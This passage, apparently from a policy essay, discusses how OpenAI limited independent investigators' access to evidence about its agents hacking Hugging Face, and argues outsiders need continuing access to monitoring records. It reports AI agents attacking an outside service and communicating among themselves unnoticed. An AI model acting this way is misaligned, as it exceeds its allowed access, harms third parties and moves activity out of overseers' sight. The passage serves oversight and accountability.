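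Developers currently hold most of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the first signs in May that agents were communicating, the alarm of 27 June and the server crash of 4 July. OpenAI disclosed these earlier warnings in its own report, but the independent investigators could not examine why staff had missed them. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was also limited, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on information not yet public. METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If developers are to learn about a model's dangers by releasing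 it gradually, outsiders would need continuing access to the monitoring records, including those from before anyone noticed a problem.
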